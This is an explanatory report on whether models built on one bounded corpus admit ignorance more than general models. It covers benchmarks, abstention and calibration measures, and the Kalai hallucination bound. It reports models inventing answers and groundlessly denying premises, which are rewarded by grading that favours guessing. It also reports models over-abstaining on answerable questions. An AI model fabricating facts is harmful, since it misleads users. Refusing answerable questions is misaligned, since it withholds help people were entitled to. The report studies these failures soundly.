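# Do models built on one bounded corpus admit what they do not know better than general models?

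## What a narrow model is and how honesty about its limits is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Most models in everyday use are general. Their developers trained them on a large share of the public web, along with books and computer code, and users ask them about anything. A smaller group draws on one bounded corpus, a fixed collection of text whose contents somebody could list and search, such as one person's letters and papers, a single wiki, or everything printed in English before 1913.

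Users will eventually ask a model built on one bounded corpus about something the corpus doesn't cover. The model can then admit that it has no answer, or it can make one up. Researchers can test whether narrow models admit ignorance more often than general ones, but the result depends heavily on what kind of narrow model they build and which responses they count as honest.

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word). A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of texts. One variety, instruction tuning, uses pairs of requests and responses to train the model to answer. Retrieval leaves the parameters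 unchanged. A search program finds passages in a collection that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

### Three ways to make a model narrow

The most thorough method is to pretrain a model from scratch on only the bounded corpus, which gives a corpus-only model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from digitised books in Harvard's library. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers similar models for Polish text from before 1918, and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text. These corpora are small by the standards of the field, but a prolific author's papers might come to only five million words, about a ten-thousandth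 of TypewriterLM's corpus and far too little to teach a model English from scratch.

Even a corpus-only model may pick up knowledge of the later world, which is usually called leakage. It can come from library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes added later to old books. It can also come from instruction tuning, because present-day people or models normally write the example answers. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only responses made from the words of a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the instructions for their set of 1,000 examples, which human reviewers then checked for anachronism.

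Anyone who wants a model of one person's archive will therefore start from a general model. Fine-tuning it on the archive gives a corpus-tuned model. Attaching a search engine to it, without changing its parameters, gives a corpus-grounded system. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps of such a system. Software cuts the documents into short chunks, a retriever picks the chunks most similar to the question, a reranker reorders them by relevance, and the language model writes an answer from the top few.

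Corpus-tuned and corpus-grounded systems both keep what the general model learned in pretraining, its parametric knowledge. A model tuned on a firm's wiki will very likely still name the capital of Peru. These systems can therefore answer questions that their corpus doesn't cover, while a corpus-only model is limited roughly to what its corpus contains. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives some idea of how much models can answer without the corpus. It tested 27 models on a standard set of questions built from the public wiki of the video game Minecraft. With no wiki passages to read, the models still earned 24.3% of the marks, on average, on questions that the wiki answers.

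Parametric knowledge can also cause errors in a corpus-grounded system. Leung and colleagues asked their system for the total liabilities of a company called Artistic Creations at the end of 2019. The documents did not support an answer, but the system used general ideas about finance to calculate one. It started with a figure of $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added a restructuring, and reported $85 million.

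Researchers disagree about whether drawing on parametric knowledge is itself a fault. Leung and colleagues count over-reliance on it as an error even when the knowledge is factual. Thakur and colleagues let models use whatever they know, and treat abstention as correct only when neither the retrieved passages nor the model's parameters can supply the answer. The right rule probably depends on the job. A historian who asks what a diarist wrote wants an answer from the diary alone, while a player in the middle of a game will take an answer from any source.

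### Abstention, premise denial and invention

Some questions can't be answered from either the corpus or the model's parameters. DeclineCraft includes 300 designed to be of this kind. In one, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armour until 29 July 2025, and the copy that the models could search ends at 31 March 2025. A search returns passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which look helpful but don't contain the answer.

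Thakur and colleagues print three model responses. Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained, with the response "The provided context does not contain the answer" and a note that it would need information on whether such armour exists. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, produced a premise denial, which is a groundless claim that the thing in the question does not exist. Its response was that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, followed by the figure for golden horse armour, 7. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, working without search, invented an answer of 8 points, but the same model abstained when given wiki passages.

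Premise denial, in which a model rejects something the question assumes, can pass for caution, but it is a claim about the world that nothing available to the model supports. The model's sources end at a certain date, and the user may be asking later. Thakur and colleagues hold that the denial is unfounded even if it was true when the sources ended. This seems right, because the mistake is to infer that something is not real from its absence in the sources. Leung and colleagues found the same mistake with business records. Asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, their system answered that it had raised nothing, although the passages covered 2018 and did not mention fundraising.

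This report counts both premise denials and invented answers as hallucinations, meaning statements given as fact that are false or that nothing available to the model supports. Some benchmarks count a premise denial as a successful refusal, and this choice can change which model scores higher. With retrieval on, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. If premise denials count as well, the figures become 72.0% and 73.9%.

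It also matters who or what uses the answer. A player who has just picked up copper horse armour will know that the denial is wrong, but a program that takes the answer as input to its next step may not detect the error.

Another language model usually sorts the responses into categories, since there are many thousands of them. In DeclineCraft, the automatic judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 responses. Most disagreements were over replies that contain the abstention sentence but then deny the premise.

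### The measures

The most direct measure takes only the questions that a system has no means of answering:

correct abstention rate = abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions

A system that declined everything would score 100%. So Thakur and colleagues pair it with a measure taken on the questions whose answers are in the corpus:

answerable attempt rate = answerable questions attempted ÷ all answerable questions

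*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports the complement, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, as the over-abstention rate. Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. The formula does not check for that, so it gives an upper limit on true over-abstention. In a clear case from DeclineCraft, Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, was asked which creature scares off a cave spider. It responded that its context did not contain the answer, although the top passage contained the words that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

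Instructions alone can change both rates a lot. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to answer only from the supplied text, and gave them a single passage per question. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. Many refusals of answerable questions were reasonable, since the passage was the right one less than half the time. Still, a strict prompt can easily give a system a high correct abstention rate.

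The next measure concerns the quality of the answers that a system does give:

accuracy among answered questions = correct answers ÷ questions attempted

Statisticians call the error rate among answered questions "risk" and the fraction of all questions answered "coverage". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither number means much without the other. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing the questions to decline, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Declining questions at random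 would also reduce a model's total errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair test holds the answer rate fixed.

A different measure asks what a model does when it fails to get the right answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sort answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. From these they compute what may be called the guess share:

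guess share = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Jackson and colleagues call this the hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for incorrect answers as a share of all questions, which is usually a much smaller number, so comparing figures from two papers requires checking the denominator. The guess share also does not measure how much a model knows. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a guess share of 81%, while Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a guess share of 26%. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers, but also more than twice as many wrong ones (about 49% of all questions against 22%). In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model again does not have the lowest guess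 share.

Several authors combine their measurements into one score. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divide by the number of questions and multiply by 100. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested. Thakur and colleagues combine the attempt rate A and the correct abstention rate C into a balanced F1 score, which simplifies to 2A ÷ (A + 2 − C). A system that never abstains gets 67%, so 70% is a poor score.

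Other papers use other names. In the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), abstention recall, or prudence score, is the share of cases needing abstention in which a model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were right. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports precision close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets, and takes this to mean that models rarely over-abstain. However, precision depends on the mix of questions, and a test with many unanswerable ones inflates it. The benchmark's recall figures are more informative. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had the highest accuracy, 0.81, but a recall of 0.46, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had an accuracy of 0.78 and a recall of 0.66.

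Behind any decision to abstain there is, or ought to be, some estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between such estimates and the facts:

a model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct

Of a hundred answers given at 70% confidence, about seventy should be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) describes a common way to get a confidence figure from a model. The model answers the same question several times, with some variation, and its confidence is the share of these repeats that agree with its main answer. The system abstains when the share is low. However, if a model invented the answer "8 armour points" and gave it ten times out of ten, this method would assign it full confidence.

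All of these measures need a model that can hold up its end of a question and answer. Some corpus-only models have had no instruction tuning and merely continue text. For them researchers can use surprisal, how improbable a model finds a given piece of text, which Luo and colleagues compute in bits per byte:

surprisal = −ln(probability that the model gives the text) ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

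One test measures surprisal on one-line descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model whose knowledge stops in 1913 should assign lower probability, and so higher surprisal, to descriptions of later events. Surprisal is evidence of what a model has absorbed, but only indirect evidence of its honesty, because a model can assign a very low probability to a statement and still talk fluently about it when a user asks.

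### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus-only model trained on a newspaper archive and a general model without access to the archive both take a test of 100 questions. The archive contains the answers to only 50 of them.

On the 50 questions inside the archive, the narrow model gets 43 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 5. The general model gets 30 right and 18 wrong and abstains on 2. The narrow model was not trained on the answers to any of the 50 questions outside the archive. It abstains on 30, denies the premise of 15 and invents answers to 5. The general model learned the answers to 30 of these questions in pretraining and gives them correctly. The other 20 concern events after both models' training text ends. On those, the general model abstains on 14 and invents answers to 6, while the narrow model abstains on 12, denies the premise of 6 and invents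 answers to 2. The table counts a premise denial as a wrong answer.

| Measure | Narrow | General | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all 100 | 43% | 60% | General |
| Wrong, of all 100 | 22% | 24% | Narrow |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 43/65 = 66% | 60/84 = 71% | General |
| Guess share | 22/57 = 39% | 24/40 = 60% | Narrow |
| Declined, of the 50 inside the archive | 10% | 4% | General |
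| Abstained, of the 50 outside the archive | 60% | 28% | Narrow |
| Abstained, of the 20 that neither can know | 60% | 70% | General |

Different rows favor different models, but the last two matter most. On the 50 questions outside the archive, the narrow model seems more than twice as ready to admit ignorance, but the general model knew the answers to 30 of them, so pleading ignorance there would have been odd, even a little dishonest. On the 20 questions that neither model can know the answer to, the general model admits ignorance more often. Under the lenient rule, which counts premise denials as refusals, the narrow model leads again, with 18 out of 20 to the general model's unchanged 14.

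### Questions that neither system can know

A fair comparison therefore needs questions whose answers are missing from the corpus and from the parameters of both systems. Leaving a fact out of the searchable collection does not remove it from the parameters. The usual solution is to ask about facts newer than the models' training data. Thakur and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from 170 wiki pages created after March 2025, and compared that date with each model's published knowledge cut-off where there was one. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the answers were too recent for the models to know.

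Thakur and colleagues then checked for leakage by asking the models the 300 questions without search. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose knowledge stops in June 2024, earned 19.8% of the marks. It cannot have read the pages, so these must have been good guesses from older rules of the game. No other model did better, and they found no evidence that any model had learned the later pages. The check is weak, because a model could have learned a few of those pages and still scored below 19.8%. It does show that a model can guess some answers it has no way of knowing, and that a lucky guess can be mistaken for knowledge.

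Another method is to ask about something invented. Itai and colleagues take an ordinary question, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and replace the title with that of a nonexistent novel, *Starlight Reverie*. No model can know the author, whatever text it was trained on. But a model could correctly reply that the novel does not exist, so the method is poorly suited to distinguishing abstention from denial of the premise.

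Neither route makes the questions equally hard for both systems. Luo and colleagues point out that modern tests make it difficult to tell whether a historical model fails because it reasons poorly or because modern language is unfamiliar to it. When a general model is asked about last month's software release, its training data covers the words in the question and lacks only the answer. For a model whose training text ends in 1913, many of the words in the question may be new, and it may abstain for that reason.

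## Three views of what a bounded corpus does to honesty

A model built on one bounded corpus will be asked many questions it cannot answer, and researchers disagree about what it will do. Some expect it to admit ignorance more readily than a general model, because it has less partial knowledge to mislead it. Others expect it to invent more answers. A third group thinks the corpus hardly matters, because developers determine how a model handles ignorance when they train it to answer and grade the results. Few of these people were writing specifically about bounded corpora. Most wrote about small models, fine-tuning, note-taking software or history, so applying their arguments here takes some extrapolation, and several of them offer arguments for more than one view.

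### Narrowness helps

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, published with a paper on the subject in September 2025, disputes the claim that only large models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating. OpenAI writes, "It can be easier for a small model to know its limits," and gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its own answer.

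One view is that total ignorance is easier to recognise than partial ignorance. A general model's training data includes a little about almost everything, so the model can usually build a false answer to an obscure question from something like a similar name or a typical date. A bounded corpus contains nothing about large parts of the world. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so a small model need not be at a disadvantage.

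However, the argument is much stronger for questions far from the corpus, like the Māori question, than for many of the questions people ask a narrow model. Someone consulting a diarist's papers may well ask for the birthday of the diarist's brother, whom the papers mention without giving the date. The narrow model is then in the same position as the model that knows some Māori.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. A bounded corpus is attractive partly because it resembles such a database. Its owner can list the contents, so a system could in principle look up whether the answer is there. The resemblance is fairly close for a corpus-grounded system but poor for a corpus-only model, whose parameters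 include no list of what it has read. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, similarly notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles drawn from the same training data.

Makers of source-bound tools have a more practical argument. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents the user uploads. Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing NotebookLM*, that this grounding "does seem to reduce the risk" of hallucinations, but that users should still check the answers. Checking is easy because most answers come with citations, which Google's help page describes as direct quotes from the sources. A biographer who asks for every meeting between Houdini and Conan Doyle can click through to the passages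 in her own notes. According to TWiT, a podcast network, Johnson has since made the stronger claim that restricting answers to the user's documents dramatically reduces false information. Martin and Johnson both worked on the product, and neither statement comes with a figure.

A closed collection is also easier to check. A quotation can show that a claim has support, but somebody has to search the whole collection to show that it contains nothing on a subject. That is feasible for one person's letters but not for the web. This makes a false answer easier to catch, though it doesn't make the model less likely to give one.

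Historians make the case for corpus-only models. *History LLMs*, which Göttlich, Loibner and Voth wrote for the Zurich group that trained Ranke-4B, objects that general models "cannot forget". A historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't un-know the Second World War, and no prompt can remove that knowledge from a model trained on modern text. In their view fine-tuning doesn't remove it either. They describe the work of Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert, who prompted a model to take on an identity from a given period, added checks for anachronisms, and now want to train their own model on period text. Göttlich and colleagues hold that models trained only on text from before a cut-off date reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of the time more reliably. Such models lack the later knowledge that a general model can only pretend to lack. However, a model whose training text ends before 1914 can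 still describe that year with confidence.

If this view is right, a corpus-only model should have the highest correct abstention rate, especially on questions far from its corpus. Leakage would spoil the effect, because a few stray modern facts would turn total ignorance into half-knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their own model, talkie, had some knowledge of the United Nations even though they trained it on English text from before 1931. Corpus-grounded systems should also do well, because an empty search result is a clear signal to abstain. Corpus-tuned models should gain little, because they keep the half-knowledge of the general model they are built on.

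### Narrowness harms

The opposing case starts from supervised training on question-and-answer pairs, as in instruction tuning. John Schulman of OpenAI made the argument in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg (2023) expanded on it in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If the model already has the fact in a pair from pretraining, it learns to draw on what it knows. If it lacks the fact, it may simply memorise the pair, which does no harm and little good, or it may learn more generally to produce the right sort of answer without knowing it. Goldberg writes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Developers can't leave out the harmful examples because they don't know which facts the model has.

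A private archive makes this worse, since it consists largely of facts that a general model has never met. Suppose somebody turns an eighteenth-century merchant's letters into a thousand questions and answers, such as what he paid for indigo in March 1768, and fine-tunes a general model on them. The model knows none of the prices. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe what it can learn instead, which they call an intelligent "blind guess":

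blind guess = the one distribution of answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples

Loss is the training penalty for predicting the wrong text. For the merchant's letters, the blind guess would be something like a plausible sum in pounds and shillings. Kang and colleagues tested their hypothesis that a tuned model falls back on its blind guess when given an unfamiliar question of the same general style. If so, the model would also give a price when asked about a cargo that the letters never mention.

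*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests what it calls a common conjecture, that training a model on new facts encourages it to hallucinate, and names Schulman, Goldberg and several others as sources for the idea. The idea is still current enough to appear in the title of a 2026 paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which models under supervised fine-tuning learned mainly the style of the examples and not their facts, which can lead them to write false things confidently. A model of one merchant's archive with this problem would sound like him without knowing what he knew.

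In the comments under Goldberg's essay, KastanDay thought that the argument worked only for light fine-tuning of a model's last few layers, because changing all the parameters would add the new facts to the model's knowledge, much as pretraining does, and pretraining does not teach a model to lie. That last claim is doubtful, since *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models start hallucinating about people absent from their training data as soon as they acquire any knowledge. Another reader, eminorhan, pointed to the paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that hallucinated less after supervised training than before it. This is a fair objection to the view that supervised training always does harm, but it probably applies less to tuning on a private archive, where almost every example contains a new fact.

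Apart from the effects of fine-tuning, a narrow model may lack the broad knowledge needed to recognize that a question is strange. Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ substantially from the training text as one cause of error, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Far more questions are of this type for a narrow model. A general model has at least seen the words in a question about recent events. A model with no text from after 1913, asked who won the Battle of Britain, has seen "battle" and "Britain" but not the name of the event, and could answer by describing an earlier battle.

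If these arguments are right, corpus-tuned models should be the least honest, and should get worse as they absorb more new facts. They should also start inventing answers on subjects unrelated to the archive, where the original model would have abstained. Corpus-only models should talk freely about a later world they know nothing about, or deny that it exists. Corpus-grounded systems should be more honest. Goldberg limits his argument to questions that a model answers from its own knowledge, and thinks supervised training is very effective where the answer has to come from a supplied text. That makes retrieval the safest way to specialize in one corpus, at least when the search finds something useful. When it doesn't, the model falls back on its own knowledge, and Goldberg's argument seems to apply again.

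### Training decides

The main thesis of Kalai and colleagues is that models guess because developers reward guessing; it does not concern small models or new facts. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains, and developers try to raise the score. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the same criticism of the training that follows pretraining.

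OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Both are general models and gave about the same share of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that removing errors from the training text and adding admissions of ignorance would cure most hallucinations. A carefully edited archive is therefore not enough by itself. In the 2025 paper they deny that search is a cure either, because the usual grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". In a corpus-grounded system, search fails in this way on questions that the collection doesn't cover.

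People who fear fine-tuning often end up close to this position, because they think better training can undo the damage. Goldberg recommends reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a person or a program scores them. One scheme he suggests gives very high scores to correct answers, medium-low scores to abstentions and strongly negative scores to wrong answers. He warns that this is hard to get right and that the model may learn to abstain too often. Kang and colleagues have a simpler remedy for supervised training. They relabel the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", so that the model learns to abstain instead of guessing blindly. The merchant's model should then admit that it can't answer a question about a missing cargo.

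A bounded corpus might even make this kind of training easier. Goldberg's difficulty was that developers don't know what their model has learned. The developers of a corpus-only model can at least search all of its training text and so, barring leakage, can write questions it has no way of answering, though they still can't tell which facts in the corpus it has retained. The developers of a corpus-tuned model have a harder job because they can search the archive but usually not the general model's pretraining text.

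If training determines honesty, a corpus-only model should be about as honest as its instruction tuning makes it. Levine and colleagues, for example, used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well talkie followed instructions. How often talkie admits ignorance should then depend much more on how the judge scored such admissions than on talkie's confinement to old books. A corpus-tuned model should answer like the examples in its tuning set. Corpus-grounded systems should differ from one another as much as the general models inside them do, which fits Thakur and colleagues' finding that Command A abstained about twice as often as the Qwen3.5 models with the same wiki to search.

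This position is incomplete, however, because Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining produces false statements before anyone grades an answer. A model with little further training may therefore invent things regardless of what benchmarks reward, and how much it invents could depend on its corpus.

### Where the predictions part

The cleanest test would give a narrow model and a general model the same training in abstention, then ask both questions that neither can answer. If half-knowledge is the main problem, the narrow model should abstain more often. If recognising a strange question takes broad knowledge, the general model should abstain more often. If abstention depends on training, the two should abstain about equally often. Comparing a company's finished chatbot with a research group's corpus-only model can't show which view is right, because the models differ in training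 as well as in breadth.

Researchers can also test whether distance from the corpus matters by asking a 1913 model about 1914 and about 1990. On the Māori argument, the question about 1990 should be easier to decline, because the corpus gives the model no partial information about the subject. On the argument from strangeness, it should be harder to decline, because the model can't relate the subject to what is in its corpus. Those who think training determines whether a model admits ignorance have no particular reason to expect either pattern.

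For fine-tuning, the useful comparison is between one general model before and after tuning on an archive. Göttlich and colleagues' reasoning suggests that little will change, since the model keeps its old knowledge. Schulman's and Goldberg's reasoning suggests that the model will make up more answers, perhaps on unrelated subjects too. Researchers could then repeat the tuning with the answers to unfamiliar examples changed to "I don't know". If the model stopped making up the extra answers, the cause would be the example answers, not the narrowness of the archive.

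All sides can expect retrieval to bring some improvement when the passages contain the answer, but they disagree about what happens when the search fails. If a failed search clearly signals that the answer is missing, any model should abstain more often. If developers have trained the model to guess, however, it should keep guessing, either from what it learned in training or from passages that only look relevant.

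## Why models trained on clean text still invent answers

A model can write false statements even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this, under some conditions, for models that have only been pretrained. Their proof appeared in an OpenAI paper in September 2025, and the *Nature* version repeats it with minor changes. It shows that writing a valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid. If a well-calibrated model cannot judge a claim, such as a birthday it has never seen, it will also make mistakes when it writes such claims.

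### From judging texts to writing them

In the judging task, half the texts are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has to label each text valid or false. Any language model can be used as the classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above a fixed threshold, and false otherwise.

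Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model and any error-free source of training text:

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that a text written by the model belongs to E.
- m is the share of the mixture that the classifier labels wrongly, with the threshold set at 1/|E|.
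- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between two probabilities: that a text written by the model is above the threshold, and that a text from the training source is.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts a false text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to m. The classifier rejects a valid text if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model gives the texts at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training source does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are only |V| of them and each gets 1/|E| or less, so the rest goes to errors.

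A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only subject is one person's birthday, which the model has never seen. There is one valid text and 364 false ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects everything, which makes m one half and δ zero. The theorem then puts the error rate at 363/364 or more, and the true rate is 364/365. If the model is instead badly calibrated and puts all its probability on one wrong date, δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero, even though the model is wrong every time.

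Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss, so training favors that correction. Later training can undo this. The 2025 paper reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem is therefore much more informative about a corpus-only model that just continues text than about a finished chatbot.

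### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to judge them. Birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues describe such facts with a simplified setting in which every question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. "I don't know" also counts as valid. In this setting, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

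N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The N term accounts for chance variation in the sample, and δ is miscalibration as before, now measured on questions with their answers. If N is large and 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

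Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training text, including those that appear only once, and it still makes about as many errors as the bound requires. All its errors are on questions that the training text never answered, so they don't come from forgetting or garbling facts it saw. The proof uses the facts that appear only once to estimate how many such questions there are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%.

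If the training text doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model's output can't depend on that answer, so we can treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier is then wrong on half of such cases on average, so doubling its error rate, m, gives the share of questions whose answers are missing from the training text.

The bound is a minimum, and models can make further errors because they learn poorly. They are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way a model represents text may cause these errors. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model can't reliably choose "her mind" over "his mind", because "She" is too far back. Corpus-only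 models are small by current standards, so some of their errors will probably have this cause.

### The calculation for a personal archive

Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and town meeting notes as examples of text full of facts that appear only once. Personal papers are similar. The merchant's price for indigo in March 1768 probably appears in only one letter.

The table applies the bound to a small archive and a very large one, assuming that 90% of the facts in an archive appear once and that each has at least 364 plausible wrong answers.

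| | 1,000 facts | 1,000,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that appear once (s) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Subtract 2/w | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 2.418 | 0.118 |
| Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | −1.523 | 0.777 |

For the large archive, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 78% of the time on questions of the same kind. A companion upper bound shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of 91% or less. For the small archive, the lower bound is −1.5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 50% only reduces the correction to 1.65, which still leaves the bound below zero. Even if every fact appeared only once, the archive would need about 8,000 facts for the bound to exceed zero.

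An older bound from Kalai and Vempala (2024) works better on small samples. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) restates it with a sampling correction of only 0.20 for 1,000 facts at 99% confidence. But the bound has another term, which depends on how rare true statements are among plausible ones. If false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, the minimum for the small archive is about 70%. If the ratio is 364 to one, as with birthdays, this bound sets no minimum either. It also doesn't account for questions or admissions of ignorance, so it is less relevant to a model that people consult.

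Experiments on small corpora suggest that models trained on a small archive can still invent answers, even when a theoretical bound is uninformative. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This was roughly half the increase expected from the share of once-only records alone. Miscalibration also increased.

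The researchers then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some training examples, and did the same with larger language models fine-tuned on short biographies. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. An archive's owner could easily try this. But the experiments counted false statements, not admissions of ignorance, so they don't show that a model trained this way would decline to answer a question about a missing letter.

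### What the bound implies outside the corpus

The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text. Some questions that the corpus can't answer meet this condition. For example, a user might ask what the merchant paid for indigo in a month from which no letter survives. The surviving letters answer similar questions about other months. The theorem was designed for this case, as long as those letters are roughly a random sample of what he might have written.

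In the setting that Kalai and colleagues construct, a calibrated model abstains as often as its source does. If the merchant answers 95% of the questions about prices that come up in the letters and admits ignorance on 5%, the model will abstain on 5% of the questions about lost months and invent a price for the other 95%. Writers of letters, diaries and wikis seldom mention what they don't know, so a model trained only on such a corpus would learn to abstain very rarely.

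The same reasoning applies to a general model that has never seen the answer. Its pretraining text may contain far more repeated facts, but they don't help with a question the text doesn't answer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the narrow model to be either more or less honest than the general one when neither has seen the answer. Each model's honesty on such questions depends on how often its training text includes examples of declining to answer questions of that type.

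The theorem doesn't cover questions foreign to the corpus, such as one about the Battle of Britain for a model trained on the merchant's letters. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption that questions match the corpus unrealistic and say that error rates may be higher where it fails, which is a reasonable guess but not part of the proof.

### Ways around the bound

A model that always responds "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free corpus. The 2025 paper notes that both fail at the basic aim of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text. OpenAI's blog post concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

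A model that only copied passages from its corpus, and otherwise declined to answer, would be useless as a general model but might serve many users of an archive well. It couldn't summarise or draw inferences, though, and users generally want both.

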